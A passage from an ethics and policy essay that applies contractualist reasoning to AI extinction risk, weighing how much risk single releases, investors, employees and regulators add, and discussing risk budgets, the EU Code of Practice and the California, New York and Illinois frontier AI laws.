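If Amodei is right, Anthropic's added risk is negative, and people would have a complaint against closing it down. A company that believes this should also be willing to lose money for safety, so the argument is more than a convenient excuse. In thezvi's account, Amodei lists decisions that he says show this willingness, including supporting a California safety law, delaying a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these decisions were costly.

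But that compares a world with the company to a world without it. To justify a particular release, Anthropic would have to show that cancelling it, or making it more carefully, would leave people no safer. Developers tend to underrate the second alternative. Even if a rival is certain to release a similar model, the developer can still choose between a well-tested version and a hasty one. The rival's release therefore can't excuse skipping precautions, even if it might excuse releasing the model.

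The estimate is also uncertain, and the developer making it has an interest in the result. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that nobody would release a similar system in her place and that a more careless rival probably would. In the first case her release adds 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and in the second it reduces the risk by 0.7 points. The expected added risk is still 0.65 points, an expected loss of about three months of life for someone with forty years left. She needs to be fairly confident in her view of her rivals before that view justifies a risky release.

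The argument can also sustain the race it takes for granted. The critic's list that thezvi reproduces includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". If several companies believe this, each has a reason to overtake the others, even though only one can be first.

Amodei answers that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because democracies must not let authoritarian states build the technology first. That is a serious reason for one democracy not to stop indefinitely, but a weaker reason against US companies slowing down together for a while, since he estimates that Chinese models are six to twelve months behind. He wants US companies to slow down, and proposes legislation that would make them. A company's definite offer to stop if its rivals did would also help people tell whether it builds the model only because others would, or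 would have built it anyway.

### Developers, investors and employees

The four answers to the question of what to judge ask different things of these people:

| What we judge | Developer | Investor | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk each decision adds | Count rivals' responses in both directions; refuse the few decisions that add a lot | May usually buy shares | May usually stay, but should report serious dangers |
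| The general permission | Release only on terms that all developers could follow, such as an independent check | Fund only companies that accept such terms | Refuse to help a company evade them |
| What developers do together | Offer to stop if enough others will, and help to build the means of checking | Use votes and influence to support binding limits | Press the company to join an agreement |
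| The sum of everyone's small risks | Release only if the total benefits outweigh the expected deaths | Ask whether the company does more good than harm | Ask the same about her own work |

A small investor adds very little risk. Suppose a company raises 50 billion dollars to pay for decisions that add 0.5 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and that the added risk is proportional to the money. Someone who invests 10,000 dollars then adds a risk of one in a billion, which shortens the expected life of a person with forty years left by little more than a second. She adds less if somebody else would have bought the shares.

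Techkoll reports that before Anthropic's share sale, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked people whether the return was worth risking the lives of those closest to them. One buyer could truthfully reply that her purchase hardly changes their chances. The question makes more sense when put to all the buyers together, because they jointly fund the whole 0.5% added risk, which is an average loss of about ten weeks of life for each relative with forty years left. The buyers could reasonably demand that the company accept outside checks before they invest, since each of them would lose little by investing elsewhere.

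Adding up complaints makes a large difference here, because a one-in-a-billion risk to each of 8 billion people amounts to eight expected deaths. That is a lot to weigh against the return on 10,000 dollars. The investor may still buy if the company's work does enough good, because her money funds the same fraction of the benefits as of the risk. So on this view, she should invest only if the company's work is worth its risk overall, however small her stake. A large investor can also make safety a condition of funding, which might change the company's decisions far more than her money does.

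An employee's work also adds little risk. If 2,000 technical staff contribute equally to a company's 0.5%, one engineer adds a 1 in 400,000 risk, which shortens each person's expected life by about 53 minutes. If she leaves and the company hires someone 95% as productive, her departure saves each person less than three minutes. Her interest in keeping the job easily outweighs any one person's complaint about losing those minutes. Across everyone alive, however, the minutes amount to about 1,000 expected deaths, so a contractualist who adds up complaints can't excuse her as easily. To justify staying, she would need to believe that the work does more good than harm, or that she can make it safer by staying.

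An employee can probably do more by speaking up than by resigning. If she has a 1% chance of stopping a decision that would add 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction, reporting the danger lowers everyone's risk by 0.02 percentage points, which is worth nearly three days of life to each person. Resigning would achieve less than a thousandth of that. Even on the increment view, she should report the danger unless doing so would require a large sacrifice.

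How much an employee risks by reporting depends partly on the company. Anthropic promises to accept anonymous reports of breaches of its policy, to protect the people who make them, and not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees are to see its full risk reports. An employee at a company without such protections might risk her career by reporting, so she has a stronger complaint against a duty to report. People who work on safety have a further reason to stay, because the company might replace them with someone less careful, or not replace them at all.

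## What regulators should count

A company deciding on one release controls only its own part of the danger, but a regulator's rule for AI developers applies to every release that fits its description. Suppose a regulator in the running example could require an independent check before each of the 100 releases of a model more capable than any before it, and the check would remove four-fifths of the danger. The rule would lower everyone's risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points, which would add nearly four months to the life expectancy of someone with forty years left. The regulator can't excuse a failure to act by pointing out that each release shortens that person's life expectancy by only a day and a half.

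The increment view therefore does much less to excuse a regulator than a company. If we apply it to the regulator's own decision, we compare the world with the rule to the world without it, which is almost the same as judging the general permission. The two views give different answers only if the regulator asks, as a company would, how much risk a particular release adds. Officials who licensed models one at a time on that basis would find only a tiny complaint against each of a thousand releases. In total they would have allowed the whole 10% risk, although nobody had asked whether 10% was acceptable.

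Officials also have to treat similar companies alike. If they approve one release because it adds only 1 in 9,500 to the risk, they have no good reason to refuse the next company whose release adds the same amount, so their first approval already works as a general permission. A legislature that passes no law also leaves in place the permission that developers are already using.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He considers the objection that this would forbid almost everything, since somebody can always imagine a disaster with a tiny probability. He replies that the probabilities experts give for a disaster from AI are very far from tiny. That reply works for a regulator considering the whole risk, but less well for someone considering one release, because a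 risk of 1 in 9,500 is small by most people's standards.

### When one country acts alone

So far the regulator's rule has covered all developers, but a national law may cover only a few. Suppose a country's companies make 50 of the 1,000 decisions. Forbidding all 50 would lower everyone's risk from 10% to about 9.5%, a gain of ten weeks of life for each person, or five weeks if half of the work moved abroad. An employee who would lose the equivalent of four months has a stronger complaint, so the government is in much the same position as a medium-sized company. A country whose companies make 700 of the decisions could lower the risk to 3.1%, a gain of about two years and nine months for each person.

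A government can also regulate foreign companies that want to do business in its territory. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". But a developer can respond by keeping a model out of the state. That would protect New Yorkers from being defrauded by the model, but not from extinction, because a model running in New Jersey could also kill them. Such rules reduce extinction risk only if the market is valuable enough that developers make the model safer instead of withholding it.

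A legislature should also count the chance that other governments will copy its law. California passed *California Senate Bill 53* first (State of California, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (WTTW News, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a state-led push for a national framework in place of federal rules. If a state's law directly lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points but has a 20% chance of leading to a national law that lowers it by 2 points, four-fifths of its expected value comes from the chance of a national law.

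*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the danger of extinction from AI. It bases this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventing serious and irreversible harm. This argument addresses governments that doubt the danger is real, but it doesn't obviously address a government that accepts the danger and thinks its own law would barely reduce it.

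A contractualist can answer that government by assessing the principle it relies on, which lets any state decline to regulate if its own effect is small. If twenty countries each hosted 50 of the 1,000 decisions and all followed this principle, nobody would regulate anything, and everyone would lose four years. A small country still need not accept heavy burdens for a gain of ten weeks. It could pass a law that takes effect once enough other countries have passed similar ones, which would burden it little in the meantime and give the others a reason to join.

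### A 1% risk budget

A regulator who wants to control the total could set a *risk budget*, meaning a cap on the extinction risk from all AI decisions together, and divide it among them. Suppose that the cap is 1% and the regulator expects 1,000 decisions. Each decision may then add at most

1 − 0.99^(1/1000) ≈ 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000, which takes about three and a half hours of expected life from someone with forty years left. If every developer uses the full allowance, that person loses nearly five months in total.

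The limit on each decision controls the total risk only if the regulator has guessed the number of decisions correctly. If developers make 10,000 decisions at the limit, the total risk is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 9.5%. Every developer would have obeyed the rule, but people would be almost as badly off as without it.

Regulators have trouble predicting how many AI models their rules will cover. The EU has special rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the experts who led the drafting of its safety code assumed that these would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. Their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page notes that the law presumes a model is covered if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and that by some estimates there will be hundreds of such models within a few years. Suppose a regulator had limited the total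 extinction risk to 1% and divided it among 60 models, allowing each about 1 in 6,000. If 300 models arrived and each used its full allowance, the total risk would be 4.9%.

Developers can also change the number themselves. If the limit applies to each release, a company can get ten allowances by dividing one release into ten. The state laws already block similar tricks in their rules about which companies they cover. California counts the computing used for later modifications together with the original training run, and a company's revenue together with that of its affiliates, so a developer can't escape the law by training in stages or splitting itself up. A budget would need a similar rule for adding up risk.

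A regulator could avoid guessing by deducting the risk of each approved release from the budget until nothing is left. But then developers would rush to use the budget before their rivals did. An annual budget would reduce the rush, but the total risk would keep growing, and 0.1% a year adds up to 3.9% over forty years. The regulator could instead allow half of the remaining budget each year, so that the total never exceeds 1%. But by the tenth year, developers would have a risk of only about 1 in 100,000 to share among them, however useful their models had become.

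Someone also has to decide who gets the allowances, and one option is to sell them. When factories trade pollution permits, the pollution may end up concentrated in a few neighbourhoods. Extinction risk can't be concentrated like that, so the people in danger have no reason to care which company uses a given part of the budget, except for what they get in return, which may matter a lot to them. An advertising company might outbid a company that is looking for cures, and people who gain nothing from the advertising could object that it wasn't worth the risk to them.

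Governments would have to share the budget as well, and they might each favour a different method, such as dividing it by population or by the size of their AI industries. If ten governments fail to agree and each adopts its own 1% budget, the total risk can reach 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, even though each limit is strict on its own.

### Estimates too rough to enforce

Even a well-designed budget depends on estimates that may be badly wrong. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986. NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. In an appendix to the inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Suppose a regulator approves 1,000 decisions, believing that each adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, but ten of them really add 1 in 100.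 The total risk is then about 10.5% instead of 1%, and almost all of it comes from those ten decisions.

The *Challenger* case also suggests that the regulator should be careful about whose estimates it uses. Engineers at the company that supplied the rocket seals advised against launching in the cold. The company's managers agreed at first, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. An AI company that estimates the danger from its own product is under similar commercial pressure and has fewer past failures to learn from.

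Price points out that people who can't avoid a choice have to use rough probabilities, since doing nothing also carries risks. That is a good reason to use them in setting policy, but they are harder to use in enforcement. If a regulator accused a company of adding a 1 in 50,000 risk of extinction when the limit was 1 in 100,000, the company could easily find an expert who put the figure at 1 in 200,000, and a court would have no way to decide between the two estimates.

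A regulator could instead use the budget to choose rules, and then enforce the rules. Suppose each training run for a record-breaking model adds between 0.01% and 0.1% to the risk of extinction. A budget of 1% would then allow between 10 and 100 runs. A cautious regulator could start by permitting 10, require outside testing for each, and raise the number if better evidence showed the risk was at the lower end. Inspectors can count training runs and check whether each model had outside testing, even though they can't measure a risk of 1 in 1,000.

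### What the laws make developers assess

Neither the EU's code nor the three state laws set a risk budget or require developers to assess the combined risk from all AI companies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account to date of what the EU expects. The Code applies its test to one model at a time. Signatories may proceed with a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". They must also decide whether "the overall systemic risk" is acceptable, but in context this seems to mean all the dangers from that one model.

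Signatories choose their own criteria, add a safety margin, and justify the result to the EU's AI Office. They may express the risk in words, for example by rating the probability as "unlikely" and the impact as "high". The AI Office will receive reports from every signatory, so it is well placed to estimate the combined risk. But it can't add up verbal ratings, so it would have to ask for numbers or make its own estimates.

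Some parts of the Code do take other companies into account. The security requirements are meant to prevent theft and unauthorised release, but a model is exempt if the public can already download a more capable one. This exemption is based on added risk, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model. However, it lets a single company lift the security requirements from every weaker model by publishing a powerful one.

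The Code also reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. For example, its developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators the usual free access after release. This comparison works badly for loss of control, because the risks from different models add up. If ten models each carry a 0.1% risk, each is as safe as the first, but their combined risk is about 1%.

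The state laws assess what one developer does with one model. In California, a "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of ..." will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in "a single incident". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois use the same test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition virtually identical to the other two.

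Extinction is severe enough to count, but the laws don't say how probable a harm has to be before the risk is "material". A developer could argue that 1 in 9,500 is too low, but it would be much harder to argue that about 10%. The choice of what to assess may therefore decide whether the laws apply.

The definition limits one version of the argument that someone else would do it anyway. It excludes harm from information that is publicly available in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A company can therefore excuse a model that repeats a chemistry textbook, but not one that repeats what a rival's model already provides. In the North and South case, neither laboratory could escape the definition by pointing to the other's release, although neither release adds any risk. New York's law is more lenient once harm has occurred, because a large developer accused of causing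 it may still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible.

California's and New York's legislatures both state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". This is close to James's idea of collective due care, but it is one of the laws' stated reasons, not one of the duties they impose. Those duties are mostly about transparency. A large developer must publish a safety plan with thresholds that it sets itself, follow the plan, and report serious incidents. In New York and Illinois, it must also have a current disclosure statement and pay a fee before it may operate a frontier model. This is literally a general permission, but it doesn't depend on meeting a level of safety.

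From 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law, including the requirement to follow its own plan. Five auditors could each approve a company that had followed its plan, even if the five companies together exposed everyone to an unacceptable risk.

A regulator could add the missing assessment without much new paperwork. Under all three laws, large developers send a state office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. The offices have to publish combined information about safety incidents, but not about risks. Illinois lets developers comply by following federal rules if these are at least as strict on matters such as audits, and California's law allows something similar for reporting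 incidents. If Congress passed such rules, one national regulator could ask the companies for comparable risk estimates and add them up, which no auditor of a single company can do.

### Small gains in safety and heavy costs for a few

Safety rules can also create the opposite problem, in which everyone gains a little and a few people lose a lot. Suppose a testing rule would lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, which would add about a day and a half of expected life for someone with forty years left. In one version, the rule forces a small company to close, and its founder, Nadia, loses something that matters as much to her as six months of life. In another, it delays a model that doctors need to save Omar's life.

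| What we judge | If Nadia loses her company | If Omar dies |
|---|---|---|
| The risk this one rule removes | Reject the rule | Reject the rule |
| A general policy of adopting such rules | Adopt it if there are enough rules and different people pay for them | Reject it |
| What developers do together | Adopt the rule if the costs are fairly shared | Look for an exemption, because Omar did not create the danger |
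| The sum of everyone's small gains | Adopt the rule | Adopt the rule |

On the increment view, Nadia and Omar each have a much stronger complaint than anyone who would lose a day and a half without the rule.

A general policy differs from a single rule because the same people gain from every rule. A hundred such rules would lower the extinction risk from 10% to 9%, which gives everyone nearly five months of expected life. If each rule closes a different company, each founder loses the equivalent of six months but gains nearly five, so she is only about a month worse off. Everyone else would lose nearly five months without the policy. The policy therefore passes the contractualist test, although each rule fails on its own. With these numbers, it needs about 63 rules to pass. It would fail if each rule instead led to a named patient's death, because no one else has nearly as much at stake.

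Nadia could propose the same policy without the rule that closes her company. She would gain six months, and nobody else would lose more than a day and a half. But the other 99 founders could propose the same for their own rules, and if the regulator exempted all of them, nothing would be left of the policy. To get an exemption for herself, Nadia would need to point to a relevant difference, such as her rule being far more burdensome than the others for the same gain in safety. A regulator who took such objections seriously would drop the worst rules and keep the rest.

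Judging developers collectively weakens Nadia's complaint, because she helped create the danger. She can still object to an unfair share of the costs. A two-million-dollar test might ruin her company and make no difference to a large one that adds more risk. The state laws address this by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, and the EU's Code allows smaller companies simpler ways to comply. But a small company's model can be dangerous too, and California's legislature said that it might need further laws if smaller companies came to pose a significant catastrophic risk.

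If we add up small gains, the rule saves 800,000 lives in expectation across 8 billion people, which outweighs the loss of a company or of one patient. But small losses count too, so the rule would not be justified if delaying useful products took the equivalent of two days of life from everyone.

Governments can often reduce the conflict, for example by compensating Nadia. If her company is worth 50 million dollars, a country with 100 million taxpayers could replace its value for 50 cents each, which is a good price for a day and a half of life. Money wouldn't help Omar, but the regulator could let his doctors use the model under supervision while testing continued. The European Commission's Code encourages developers to look for precise safeguards like this, which reduce biological dangers "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". If a regulator could protect Nadia and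 Omar this easily and didn't, they could reasonably object even if the rule made everyone safer.
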